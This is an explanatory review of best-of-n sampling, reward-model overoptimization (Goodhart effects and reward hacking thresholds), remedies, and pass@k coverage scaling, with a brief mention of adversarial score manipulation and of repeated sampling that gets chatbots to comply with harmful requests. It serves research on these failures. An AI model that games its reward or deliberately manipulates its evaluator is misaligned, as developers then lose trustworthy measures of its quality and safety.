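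The researchers sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 training prompts and arranged them in 300 pairs per prompt. The training sets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they calculated the average gold reward at a range of n up to 8,192 (about 8 nats) and recorded the highest average.

This peak gain grew very slowly with the number of comparisons, M. The formula that Aouad and colleagues propose is:

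peak gain = a + b·√(log M)

R², the share of the variation that a formula accounts for, measures the fit and is 1 when the fit is perfect. With clean labels, R² was 0.992 for the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, 0.989 for the 1.7-billion one and 0.972 for the 4-billion one. For the smallest proxy, R² was only 0.803 for a formula with √M and 0.571 for one with M. The gain therefore grows far more slowly than the training set for all three proxies.

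The evidence for √(log M) over plain log M is much weaker. With clean labels, statistical tests favoured √(log M) for the two larger proxies but found no clear difference between the formulas for the smallest, where log M scored 0.990, almost the same as √(log M). When the researchers instead drew each label at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which reversed 33.6% of the labels, √(log M) scored slightly lower than log M for the smallest proxy (0.951 against 0.954) and slightly higher for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy (0.963 against 0.957).

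The formulas are hard to tell apart because √(log M) is almost a straight line in log M as M grows from 600 to 300,000, rising only from 2.53 to 3.55. Their practical implications are also similar. According to the √(log M) formula, doubling the largest dataset would add about 9% as much as the preceding 500-fold increase did.

Aouad and colleagues got nearly the same results when they replaced best-of-n with exponential reweighting, which gives the highest average proxy reward for a given KL divergence. With the smallest proxy and clean labels, R² was 0.991. The slow growth therefore doesn't seem specific to best-of-n.

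A limitation of the design is that the numbers of prompts and training steps grew along with M. Each training prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Each proxy made one pass through its data, using 600 comparisons per step, so it trained for one step on the smallest dataset and 500 on the largest. The formula therefore describes the combined effect of more comparisons, more prompts and more training. The four-pass test from 2022 suggests that extra steps alone do little, but neither experiment shows how much a developer would gain by collecting more comparisons on the same prompts.

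Aouad and colleagues fitted a formula for the height of the peak but not for the number of samples at which it occurs, although their appendix plots the curves for four dataset sizes. The recorded height is the best value on a grid that ends at n = 8,192, so if a curve is still rising there, its true peak is higher.

### A limit set by the data

Besides the experiment, Aouad and colleagues prove that a limited number of comparisons can support only a limited gain:

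rise in average reward ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the largest KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the probability that a given answer in the collection is suitable for a new prompt. The part with K is the square-root ceiling that holds for any method when rewards are normally distributed, and the part with M is new.

M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and on average at most 2pM of them suit the new prompt. In the mathematical model, each answer's reward is independent and normally distributed, so the comparisons contain no information about any other answer. The expected reward from picking one of those other answers is therefore only the average. At best, a selector finds the highest-reward answer among the suitable ones that the comparisons cover, for an expected gain of at most σ·√(2·log(1 + 2pM)).

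Suppose p is 1 in 1,000 and M is 300,000. Then 2pM is 600, and the data limit is 3.58σ. The KL ceiling reaches the same value at 6.4 nats, or about 1,630 samples. Beyond that point, only more comparisons can raise the limit. Doubling the comparisons would raise it to 3.77σ, an increase of about 5%.

Setting the two parts equal gives n ≈ e·(1 + 2pM). Once pM is large in this model, the number of samples worth drawing grows in proportion to the number of comparisons, while the gain grows only with the square root of a logarithm. Aouad and colleagues also prove that comparing every pair within a fixed group of about √(2M) answers comes within a factor of √2 of the limit when the budgets are large.

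The formula describes the shape of the curve better than it predicts the size of a real gain. In the experiment, the test prompts and answers were new, so none of the answers had appeared in the comparisons. Taken literally, the formula would then set p to zero and allow no gain. A real reward model does better because it learns features that good answers share, and Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough stand-in for how well this knowledge carries over to new prompts. This p can't be calculated directly from a dataset. The limit also flattens once the data run out, so it doesn't explain why the gold reward falls.

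Rewards are also only approximately normal. Aouad and colleagues examined the gold scores of 8,192 answers to each of four test prompts. All four distributions had skewness between −0.22 and −0.75, compared with zero for a normal distribution, so very bad answers were farther from the average than very good ones. A shorter upper tail generally means smaller gains from selection at large n.

### What a gold reward model cannot show about people

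The riddle about the sponge shows that a gold reward model can depart from human judgement. The 6-billion-parameter gold model gave 0.55 to the pothole definition, which was selected from 30,000 samples, and 0.48 to the correct answer, "A sponge". Most people would prefer the correct answer, but the data don't include human judgements.

The proxy and gold models may also make the same mistakes. In the 2022 experiment both were GPT-3 models, and the largest proxy was half the size of the gold model. If both score long or confident answers too highly, selecting such answers raises both scores and looks like an improvement. Gao and colleagues say that their method therefore gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and probably underestimates it more as the proxy approaches the gold model's size. The gold model in the 2026 experiment comes from a different family and is more than 17 times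 the size of the largest proxy. This reduces the risk of shared mistakes but does not remove it, because separately developed reward models can still share errors that people would not make.

In a discussion of the paper, one of its authors distinguished three gaps between a reward model and what people want. The reward model may be less accurate on answers unlike those in its training data. It may not fully capture the training data. The data may also not reflect what people intend. A gold reward model makes the first two gaps measurable but leaves out the third, because the gold score is the intended goal by definition. The paper summary accompanying the discussion says this third gap plausibly contains most of the difficulty of specifying the right goal.

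Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. The human labels rewarded the appearance of success. A gold model trained on such labels would also give high scores to a hand that only appeared to grasp the ball. As n grew, both proxy and gold reward could keep rising even if the hand never held the ball.

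## Why the true reward stops rising and can fall

An imperfect selector can reduce the value of best-of-n sampling in two ways. Random noise in the scores makes selection less effective at every n, so the true reward keeps rising but more slowly than the proxy reward. Errors concentrated among the highest scores do little harm at small n, but at large n they can make the result worse than no selection. Both are cases of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues call the loss from noise regressional Goodhart and failures on unusual answers extremal Goodhart.

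### Noise in the score

Suppose the selector's score and true quality are jointly normal among the base model's answers to one prompt, with correlation ρ. Answers that score z standard deviations above average are then, on average, ρ·z standard deviations above average in true quality. If ρ is 0.5, answers that score two standard deviations above average are on average only one standard deviation above average in true quality.

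Best-of-n sees only the scores, so a winner with a given score is on average as good as any other answer with that score. The winner's score is on average E_n standard deviations above the base model's average, and therefore:

gain in true reward = ρ·σ·E_n

A selector with ρ = 0.5 achieves half the gain of a perfect selector at every n. With 64 samples, its gain is 1.17σ, about what a perfect selector achieves with five. The gain never falls as long as ρ is positive, because E_n always rises with n.

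The proxy reward gives a more flattering picture. If the score equals true quality plus independent normal noise with standard deviation τ, the score's own standard deviation is √(σ² + τ²), and ρ is σ/√(σ² + τ²). The proxy reward rises by √(σ² + τ²)·E_n, which gives:

true rise / proxy rise = σ²/(σ² + τ²) = ρ²

With ρ = 0.5, only a quarter of the rise in the score reflects a rise in the true reward. The rest comes from picking answers whose scores happened to be too high. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

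Gao and colleagues derive the same ratio and show that it also holds approximately for small, bounded noise. In their fitted curve, such noise lowers the initial slope α and leaves β, the coefficient that produces the decline, close to zero. They conclude that the declines they measured must have come from noise with a different distribution or from a different kind of error.

### Errors among the highest scores

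Now consider a selector that ranks answers perfectly, with one exception. One answer in 1,000 has a flaw that makes it 5σ worse than the average sound answer, and the selector always gives flawed answers the top score. The quality of the sound answers is normally distributed. All n samples are sound with probability 0.999^n, in which case the winner is on average E_n standard deviations above the mean. Otherwise a flawed answer wins. Measured from the average sound answer, the gain is:

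gain = σ·[0.999^n·E_n − 5·(1 − 0.999^n)]

| n | Chance of a flawed winner | Gain with the rare flaw | Gain with noise, ρ = 0.5 | Gain with a perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.66σ | 0.88σ | 1.77σ |
| 64 | 6.2% | 1.89σ | 1.17σ | 2.34σ |
| 256 | 22.6% | 1.06σ | 1.41σ | 2.83σ |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | −1.97σ | 1.62σ | 3.24σ |

With the rare flaw, the gain peaks at 1.90σ near n = 53, falls to zero near n = 470, and approaches −5σ as n grows further.

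This selector would order 99.8% of random pairs correctly in an ordinary accuracy test, because it misranks a pair only when exactly one of the answers has the flaw. The noisy selector with ρ = 0.5 would order only two-thirds correctly, yet it gives better results once n reaches about 200. Accuracy on typical pairs is therefore weak evidence of how a selector will perform at large n, where the result depends on a small set of answers that rarely appear in such a test.

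Gao and colleagues suggest that a trained reward model might make such errors because, as n grows, the selected answers become less like those in its training data and its scores become less reliable. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. They expect this extremal effect to be the main cause of the measured declines, and they interpret the fall in β for larger reward models as greater robustness. This explanation fits their curves, but they did not run an experiment that separates extremal errors from other causes.

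Their curves also leave out adversarial Goodhart, in which the model that writes the answers deliberately manipulates the score. They thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this and warned that the fitted curves might not hold for models that can.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Very large scoring errors can remove the whole gain even if they are unrelated to quality. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study a score that is the sum of true quality and an independent error. They keep only the answers that score above a threshold and calculate how average quality changes as the threshold rises.

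The outcome depends on the error's upper tail. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is extreme. If the error has a heavy tail and quality has a sufficiently lighter one, an extremely high score therefore almost always comes from an extreme error. As n grows, the average quality of the selected answers then returns to the base model's average, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, average quality instead rises without limit.

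These results also apply to best-of-n. Given the runner-up's score, the winner is a random draw from the base model's answers that score higher. Best-of-n is therefore threshold selection with the runner-up's score as the threshold, and that threshold rises with n.

If scoring errors are independent of answer quality, selection can't push the average true reward below the base model's, however heavy the errors' tail. A better answer is then always at least as likely to pass the threshold as a worse one. The rare flaw can make the result worse than no selection because the flawed answers are both overrated and bad. If they were of average quality, the gain at n = 1,000 would be 1.19σ instead of −1.97σ.

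Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in real reward models. When they scored 16,000 answers from a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model with the Starling 7B-alpha reward model, the scores looked approximately normal. The results for 30,000 strings of random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched directly for high-scoring strings, but the best ones were so improbable that using them 1% of the time would add more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03.

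This is only indirect evidence about errors, because it concerns the scores as a whole. A sample of 16,000 also contains little information about flaws that occur once in 100,000 answers. But if reward models have light-tailed errors, the declines in measured gold reward probably come from errors that depend on answer quality. Kwa and colleagues say that the independence assumption seems to fail in practice.

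### Possible shapes of the curve

Khalaf and colleagues describe the relation between proxy and true reward with a single function, r(u), which gives the true reward of the answer at quantile u of the proxy score. The winner's average true reward is then:

average true reward = ∫ r(u)·n·u^(n−1) du, integrated from 0 to 1

They classify the resulting curves by the slope of r(u) at the two ends of the ranking.

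| True reward among the lowest scores | True reward among the highest scores | Average true reward as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Rises with the score | Rises with the score | Keeps rising |
| Rises with the score | Falls with the score | Rises, then falls ("reward hacking") |
| Falls with the score | Rises with the score | Falls, then rises ("reward grokking") |
| Falls with the score | Falls with the score | Falls from the start |

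When the true reward rises and then falls as n grows, the value of n at the peak is called the hacking threshold. It is about 53 in the rare-flaw example.

The curve of true reward against n provably has at most one turning point if the true reward is bounded, no two answers have the same score, and a larger n steadily shifts probability toward higher scores. The last condition holds for best-of-n and for Best-of-Poisson, a variant with a random number of samples.

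These assumptions are not sufficient. A counterexample is r(u) = u − 0.9u^10 + 0.3u^100, which is bounded and never negative. The average of u^k among winners is n/(n + k), so the average true reward is n/(n + 1) − 0.9n/(n + 10) + 0.3n/(n + 100). This average rises from 0.42 at n = 1 to 0.55 at n = 4, falls to 0.32 at n = 83, and then climbs toward 0.40. By the table, it should rise steadily, because r(u) slopes upward at both ends. The theorem holds if r(u) switches between rising and falling at most once.

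The slopes of r(u) at its ends don't always indicate whether the average true reward rises at first. For example, if r(u) rises over the lowest-scoring fifth of answers and then falls equally steeply, the average declines from the second sample on.

Khalaf and colleagues present the theorem as showing that reward hacking is inevitable, but their own classification includes curves that never fall.

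### Average reward and win rate

Two theoretical papers reach different conclusions about how well best-of-n performs when the developer chooses the best n. Adam Block, a computer scientist at Columbia University, is an author of both.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study the average true reward. They measure the selector's error by ε, the root mean square difference between its score and the true reward over the base model's answers. They then compare best-of-n with a better model and calculate how far its average reward falls short. With R for the largest possible reward, and leaving out constant factors, the shortfall is at most:

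R·C·log(R/ε)/n + √(n·ε²)

Here C measures how much the better model differs from the base model. It is the ratio of an answer's probability under the better model to its probability under the base model, averaged over the better model's answers.

The left term shrinks as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain an answer as good as the better model's. The right term accounts for scoring errors. Best-of-n makes any answer at most n times as likely as it is in a single sample, so the mean squared error among selected answers is at most n·ε², and the average error is at most √(n·ε²).

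Ignoring logarithms, the two terms balance when n is proportional to ε^(−2/3), which leaves a shortfall proportional to ε^(2/3). Huang and colleagues prove that no choice of n lets best-of-n do better in the worst case. The best possible method has a worst-case shortfall proportional to ε. If ε is 0.001, the shortfalls are 0.01 for best-of-n and 0.001 for the best possible method, before constants.

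They also give a method that reaches this limit. It weights each answer in proportion to how far its score exceeds a cutoff, gives answers below the cutoff zero weight, and picks one at random according to the weights. A separate parameter controls the strength of selection, so the guarantee doesn't worsen as n grows. The parameter's ideal value depends on C and ε, which a developer usually doesn't know.

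The disadvantage of best-of-n disappears when the better model is at most a fixed number of times as likely as the base model to give any particular answer. This holds when answers are either right or wrong. If a fraction p of the base model's answers are right, a model that returns one of those right answers at random is exactly 1/p times as likely as the base model to give each of them. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n is then optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

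Sriraman and Block study the win rate and define the selector's error as the share of answer pairs it orders wrongly, with an adjustment for ties. By these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal, and the method of Huang and colleagues can be arbitrarily worse. Too large an n still lowers the win rate, so they propose a variant that limits how far selection can raise the probability of unlikely answers. Its guarantee doesn't worsen as n grows either.

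Both conclusions can hold because average reward depends on how bad a bad answer is, while the win rate counts only whether it loses. If the rare flaw makes an answer 50σ worse than average instead of 5σ, the selector's ranking doesn't change, so best-of-64 still wins about 92% of comparisons with a single sample. But its average reward is now 0.9σ below that of a sound answer, and average reward peaks at n = 10. The pairwise error is 0.2% in both cases, so it doesn't reflect this difference.

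The right measure depends on the task. The win rate is reasonable for choosing between two acceptable drafts of an essay. If a few answers could do serious damage, a high win rate does not by itself justify a large n.

The practical advantage of the more elaborate method is also smaller than the worst-case theory suggests. Huang and colleagues found that it beat best-of-n at every n in several cases, and that its accuracy held up as n grew. Sriraman and Block say that best-of-n with a well-chosen n mostly did better in those experiments, either in quality or by needing fewer samples. The more elaborate method therefore mainly protects against choosing n badly.

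### Robot actions

The same problem occurs when the samples are physical actions. Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and produce commands for a robot. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested one such model, π0.5, on 60 simulated tasks with safety rules. At each planning step, the model proposed up to 75 short action sequences. A physics simulator predicted each one's result and scored it for safety and progress, and the robot carried out the highest-scoring one.

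The researchers deliberately added errors to the simulator that did the scoring. In one version, the predicted object positions had random errors with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres in each direction. In the other two, the simulated arm responded too strongly or too weakly to commands.

Across all tasks and error types, selection still raised the share of attempts that completed the task without breaking a rule, from 43.8% with one sample to 47.0% with 75. With an accurate simulator, the share rose to 49.8%, so the simulator's errors removed almost half of the gain.

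Results were much worse on some tasks. In one group of tasks around simulated humans, safe completion fell from 82% at n = 30 to 70% at n = 75. When the robot had to hand over a soda, safe completion fell from 50% at n = 5 to 10% at n = 75. Khattar and colleagues chose these examples because they show the effect strongly, and the soda results come from ten attempts at each n.

A separate test gives better evidence about the mechanism. The researchers took saved decisions with 75 candidate actions each and applied a stricter rule, which discards every action the simulator predicts to be unsafe and picks the remaining one with the most progress. The rule chose an action that was in fact unsafe in 95 decisions when given the first 5 candidates, and in 161 when given all 75. More candidates gave the selector more chances to pick an unsafe action that the simulator wrongly predicted to be safe,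 and no rule based on the same predictions could have removed those actions.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is a smaller n, which also saves computation. To find the right value, a developer needs gold scores, from people or a more expensive model, for a sample of answers. Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, an algorithm that uses such a sample to estimate r(u) and then finds the n at which the average true reward stops rising. For some of the reward models they trained, the true reward fell from the start, so the best choice was not to select at all.

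Best-of-Poisson does not protect against errors in the proxy, despite its low KL divergence. In experiments by Khalaf and colleagues, its true reward also rose and then fell, so its parameter needs tuning just as n does in best-of-n.

Soft best-of-n picks a sample at random, with higher-scoring samples more likely to be chosen, so a single overrated answer doesn't always win. Khalaf and colleagues tested it on 60,000 answers to one prompt, using a proxy that matched the true reward except among the top 5% of scores, where higher scores meant lower quality. Once n reached about 50, soft best-of-n with the best temperature gave an average true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n, which was not tuned. With reward models trained on comparisons, tuned soft best-of-n reached the highest true reward that ordinary best-of-n achieved and stayed there as n grew.

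In the robot experiment, soft selection among 75 candidates raised the rate of safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% when the simulated arm responded too weakly, from 47.8% to 52.2% when it responded too strongly, and from 44.5% to 45.8% when there were errors in object positions. Khattar and colleagues compared four temperatures on the same tasks, and these are the best results. Each figure comes from 600 attempts and has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the improvements are modest and uncertain.

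Another option is an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models. Averaging the scores reduces the errors that the models make independently. If five models each have ρ = 0.5 and independent normal noise, their average score has ρ = 0.79, which increases the gain by 58% at every n. Averaging does not reduce errors that all the models share, such as a preference for long answers. This may be why Coste and colleagues still saw the gold reward decline with an ensemble of five when the training labels were noisy.

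Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, try to detect unusual answers directly. They train a small network on ordinary answers from the base model to predict the reward model's internal representation of each answer. The network's prediction error is low for answers like those in its training data and high for others. Their method, called caution, subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward model's score, so an unusual answer needs a higher score to be selected.

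They tested caution with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on two harder sets, MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard. They trained the small network only on answers to GSM8K problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512.

| Score used for selection | GSM8K, best n | GSM8K, n = 512 | MATH-500, best n | MATH-500, n = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best n | BigBench-Hard, n = 512 |
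|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward model with caution | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Caution penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the reward model alone scores 7.8 percentage points higher at its best n than at n = 512. Adding caution brings a further 3.3 points when each method uses its best n. The 15.5% improvement that Yu and colleagues cite is a relative figure, comparing the best result with caution to the reward model's result at n = 512. Caution slows the decline but does not always stop it, as the BigBench-Hard results show.

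On both harder sets, the most accurate method ignored the reward model's score and picked the most typical-looking answer. Using the score therefore reduced accuracy on those problems, even at the best n. Yu and colleagues give an example from GSM8K in which the answer that the reward model scored highest among 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the required format. With caution, short answers in the correct format ranked higher. Some of the improvement from caution may therefore come from filtering out badly formatted answers, which a simple program could do.

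Penalizing unusual answers helped much more when the penalty was based on features that the reward model had learned. On GSM8K at n = 512, caution, which uses these features, reached 81.0% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for the reward model alone in the same test. When the small network instead predicted the output of a randomly initialized network, which penalizes unusual answers in general, accuracy was at most 74.9%.

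## Pass rates when every answer can be checked exactly

The losses in the previous section all come from errors in scoring. For some right-or-wrong tasks, a selector can avoid such errors almost entirely. The program Lean, for example, accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from its rules. A developer can sample thousands of proof attempts, check each one with Lean and return the first that it accepts. The pass rate of the selected answer then equals coverage (pass@k), the share of problems with at least one correct attempt.

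Coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of the n attempts is correct, equals the accuracy of the final answers only if the checker accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one. Researchers often measure coverage on mathematics problems by comparing each attempt with an answer key. A user with a new problem has no key, so coverage is an upper limit on the accuracy that user gets. Even Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement, so if someone has translated the original problem into Lean incorrectly, a valid proof answers a different question.

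### Problems of unequal difficulty

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so:

coverage of one problem = 1 − (1 − p)^k

When p is small, the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts is close to 1 − e^(−pk), which depends only on the product of p and k. This chance reaches 50% at about 0.69/p attempts and 90% at about 2.3/p. Going from 10% to 90% takes about 22 times as many attempts, whether the problem is moderately or extremely hard. The curve for every hard problem therefore has the same S shape when plotted against the logarithm of k, and is further to the right for harder problems.

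A benchmark's pass rate is the average of many such curves. Suppose a third of its problems have p = 0.5, a third p = 0.05 and a third p = 0.001.

| k | p = 0.5 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.001 | Whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 0.1% | 18% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 40% | 1% | 47% |
| 100 | 100% | 99% | 10% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 88% |

Coverage of the whole set rises by 29, 23 and 18 percentage points over three successive tenfold increases in k. With k on a logarithmic axis, this is nearly a straight line, although none of the three groups produces one on its own. The middle group accounts for most of the gain between 1 and 100 attempts, and the hardest group accounts for nearly all of it after that. Coverage at k is roughly the share of problems with p above 1/k, so if p is spread evenly over several orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in k adds about the same share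 of problems.

An exact checker also saves computation, because sampling can stop at the first correct answer. With a limit of 1,000 attempts, the three groups need an average of 2, 20 and 632 attempts, and the average over the whole set is 218.

### Coverage with up to 10,000 samples

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured coverage on five benchmarks: 128 word problems each from the mathematics sets GSM8K and MATH, 130 problems to prove in Lean from MiniF2F-MATH, 140 competitive programming problems from CodeContests, and 300 real software issues to fix from SWE-bench Lite. On the first four, they drew 10,000 samples per problem from the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, and they also tested smaller models on MATH and CodeContests. On SWE-bench Lite, they made 250 attempts per issue with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, using software that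 lets the model search and edit files.

| Benchmark | Model | Coverage with fewer samples | Coverage with more samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 15.9% (k = 1) | 56% (k = 250) |
| MATH | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 82.9% (k = 100) | 98.4% (k = 10,000) |
| MATH | Pythia-160M | 0.27% (k = 1) | 57% (k = 10,000) |
| CodeContests | Gemma-2B | 0.02% (k = 1) | 7.1% (k = 10,000) |

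These scores come from models released in 2024 or earlier and are of interest now for the shape of the curves. The best single-attempt result on SWE-bench Lite at the time was 43%, but comparing it with the 56% favours repeated sampling. The 56% counts an issue as solved if any of 250 attempts passes the benchmark's tests, and a programmer facing a new issue may not have tests that show whether a fix is correct.

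The tests were also imperfect. Brown and colleagues found that 34 of the 300 SWE-bench Lite issues had tests that could pass a solution on one run and fail it on another. Removing those issues left the trend much the same. For 35 of 122 CodeContests problems, at least one solution that the dataset lists as correct failed the tests. They checked answers to the mathematics word problems against the answer key, and the selection methods they tried without it recovered little of the gain in coverage.

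With a usable checker, several samples from a cheap model can beat one sample from an expensive one. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total. A single attempt per issue solved 24.0% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When models are compared at the same amount of computation, the better model size depends on the benchmark. The 8-billion-parameter Llama had higher coverage than the 70-billion one on GSM8K, MATH and MiniF2F-MATH, but the larger model was almost always better on CodeContests.

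Most of the curves fitted an exponentiated power law. With c for coverage and positive constants a and b:

−log c ≈ a·k^(−b), or c ≈ exp(−a·k^(−b))

On a logarithmic axis, this formula gives an S-shaped curve that is steepest at 37% coverage and almost straight on either side of that point. The curve through the two SWE-bench Lite results has b = 0.21 and predicts 27% coverage at five attempts, fairly close to the measured 29.6%. The formula fit some curves poorly, such as the smaller Llama model's curve on MiniF2F-MATH.

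Brown and colleagues also noticed that models from the same family had curves of similar shape, shifted sideways. One would expect this if a weaker model's success rate is lower by about the same factor on every hard problem, because it would then need that many times more samples to reach the same coverage.

### Where the power law comes from

The power law is puzzling at first, because the failure rate on any single problem falls exponentially with k, which is much faster. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, trace the difference to the number of very hard problems. Let f(p) be the density of success rates across problems, and suppose that it behaves like C·p^(b−1) near p = 0. At large k, almost all the problems still unsolved have very small p, so only this part of the distribution matters:

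unsolved share = ∫ (1 − p)^k·f(p) dp ≈ ∫ e^(−pk)·C·p^(b−1) dp = C·Γ(b)·k^(−b)

The last step substitutes t = pk, which moves the factor k^(−b) outside the integral and leaves the gamma function Γ(b), a constant for a given b. When few problems remain unsolved, the unsolved share is almost equal to −log c, so this is the power law that Brown and colleagues fitted. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, coverage follows the power law at large k only if the density near zero has this form.

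The exponent b describes how common very hard problems are, since the share of problems with a success rate below x is proportional to x^b. If success rates are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, b is 1, and a tenth as many problems fall below 0.001 as below 0.01. Doubling the samples then roughly halves the unsolved share. If b is 0.35, 45% as many problems fall below 0.001 as below 0.01, and halving the unsolved share takes about seven times as many samples.

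Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, reaches the same law by assuming that failure probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1:

pass@k ≈ A·(1 − constant·k^(−β)) for large k

Levi's β is the same exponent as b. The extra factor A is the highest coverage the model can reach, and it is below 1 if the model can never solve some problems. Fitting the curves from Brown and colleagues gave a β of about 0.35 and an α, the distribution's other parameter, between 2 and 20. With β = 0.35, α = 5 and A = 1, coverage would be 7% at k = 1, 33% at k = 10, 66% at k = 100, 85% at k = 1,000 and 93% at k = 10,000.

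Levi also describes a model in which all problems are equally hard but successive attempts become more and more alike, so that k attempts help less than k independent ones would. This model fits the coverage curves well at large k, so a good fit can't establish which explanation is right. The sampling procedure counts against it, because each attempt was drawn without access to the others, which makes attempts at one problem independent. Problems also plainly differ in difficulty.

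Schaeffer and colleagues directly examined success rates for Pythia models on the 128 MATH problems and for several chatbots on 159 harmful requests, where success meant the chatbot complied. Most of the distributions had the predicted concentration near zero. They also confirmed that the failure rate on each problem fell exponentially, but this result was almost guaranteed because the standard pass@k estimator uses only the number of successes in the pool and gives a nearly exponential curve for any count.

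This explanation suggests that coverage can be forecast with less compute by fitting a distribution to the single-attempt success rates and calculating the curve from it. On synthetic data, this method estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the relative error of a line fitted to the coverage curve. The forecast still relies on an assumption about the hardest problems. With 1,000 samples per problem, success rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 will usually both produce zero successes, but they lead to very different coverage at k = 10,000.

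### When the law fails

If some problems have p = 0, coverage levels off below 100%. Adding a fourth, equally large group of impossible problems to the example above would cap coverage at 75%. A power law fitted to the early part of such a curve would wrongly predict a continued rise.

A language model normally gives every possible text a nonzero probability, but sampling settings can make p exactly zero. Brown and colleagues limited Lean proofs to 200 tokens, so no number of samples could solve a problem whose shortest proof is longer. A tiny p is just as bad in practice. None of the eight Pythia models solved any CodeContests problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each. An error in the benchmark can have the same effect. The larger Llama model solved every sampled GSM8K problem except one, which had a wrong answer key.

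Coverage can also rise faster than the law predicts. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model complied with all 159 harmful requests within the sampling limit. No group of requests was extremely resistant, so the success rate rose faster than any power law. The same must eventually happen on any finite benchmark where every p is above zero, because the unsolved share falls exponentially once k is well beyond 1/p for the hardest problem.

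### Reinforcement learning and coverage

Much of the skill of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. During this training, the model samples answers to problems, a program checks them, and an algorithm makes the correct ones more likely. Researchers agree that this raises pass@1, but not on whether it lets the model solve problems that the base model could not solve even in many attempts. Some find that it lowers pass@k at large k.

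Both effects can occur together. Suppose training changes the success rates of the three groups from 0.5, 0.05 and 0.001 to 0.95, 0.4 and 0.0001 (values invented for illustration).

| k | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 45% |
| 10 | 47% | 67% |
| 100 | 70% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 88% | 70% |

The trained model does far better with one attempt, but the base model overtakes it before k = 100 because training has lowered the chance of solving the hardest problems on any given attempt.

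*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern for mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23, including all 19 that its trained version solved.

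They also followed a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model through training with the GRPO algorithm on 2,000 Omni-MATH problems. The table gives its results on 821 other Omni-MATH problems.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 comes in the first 150 steps, when coverage hardly changes, and most of the loss in coverage comes later. Their comparison of six training algorithms also shows that training doesn't always reduce coverage. On the Omni-MATH test problems, three of the six had slightly higher pass@256 than the base model, and on 500 problems from MATH all six did.

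Yue and colleagues go further and argue that the base model's output already includes the trained model's reasoning paths. Part of their evidence is that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, but that test covered only two AIME problems.

GRPO's update rule helps explain why this training does little for the hardest problems. It samples a group of answers to one problem and weights each answer by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If every answer is wrong, the rewards are all equal and provide no signal. For a problem with p = 0.001, only 0.8% of groups of 8 contain a correct answer.

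Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, used up to 16,384 samples per problem and counted the problems that models gained and lost relative to their base models. They tested several models, including ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with unusually long training. ProRL's developers, four of whom also co-wrote *The Invisible Leash?*, had reported that such training expands what a model can solve. The second version of ProRL solved 48 problems that its base model didn't, but failed on 175 that its base model solved. On AIME 2024, the base model reached 93.3% with 8,192 samples and the first version of ProRL reached 83.3%, a difference of three problems.

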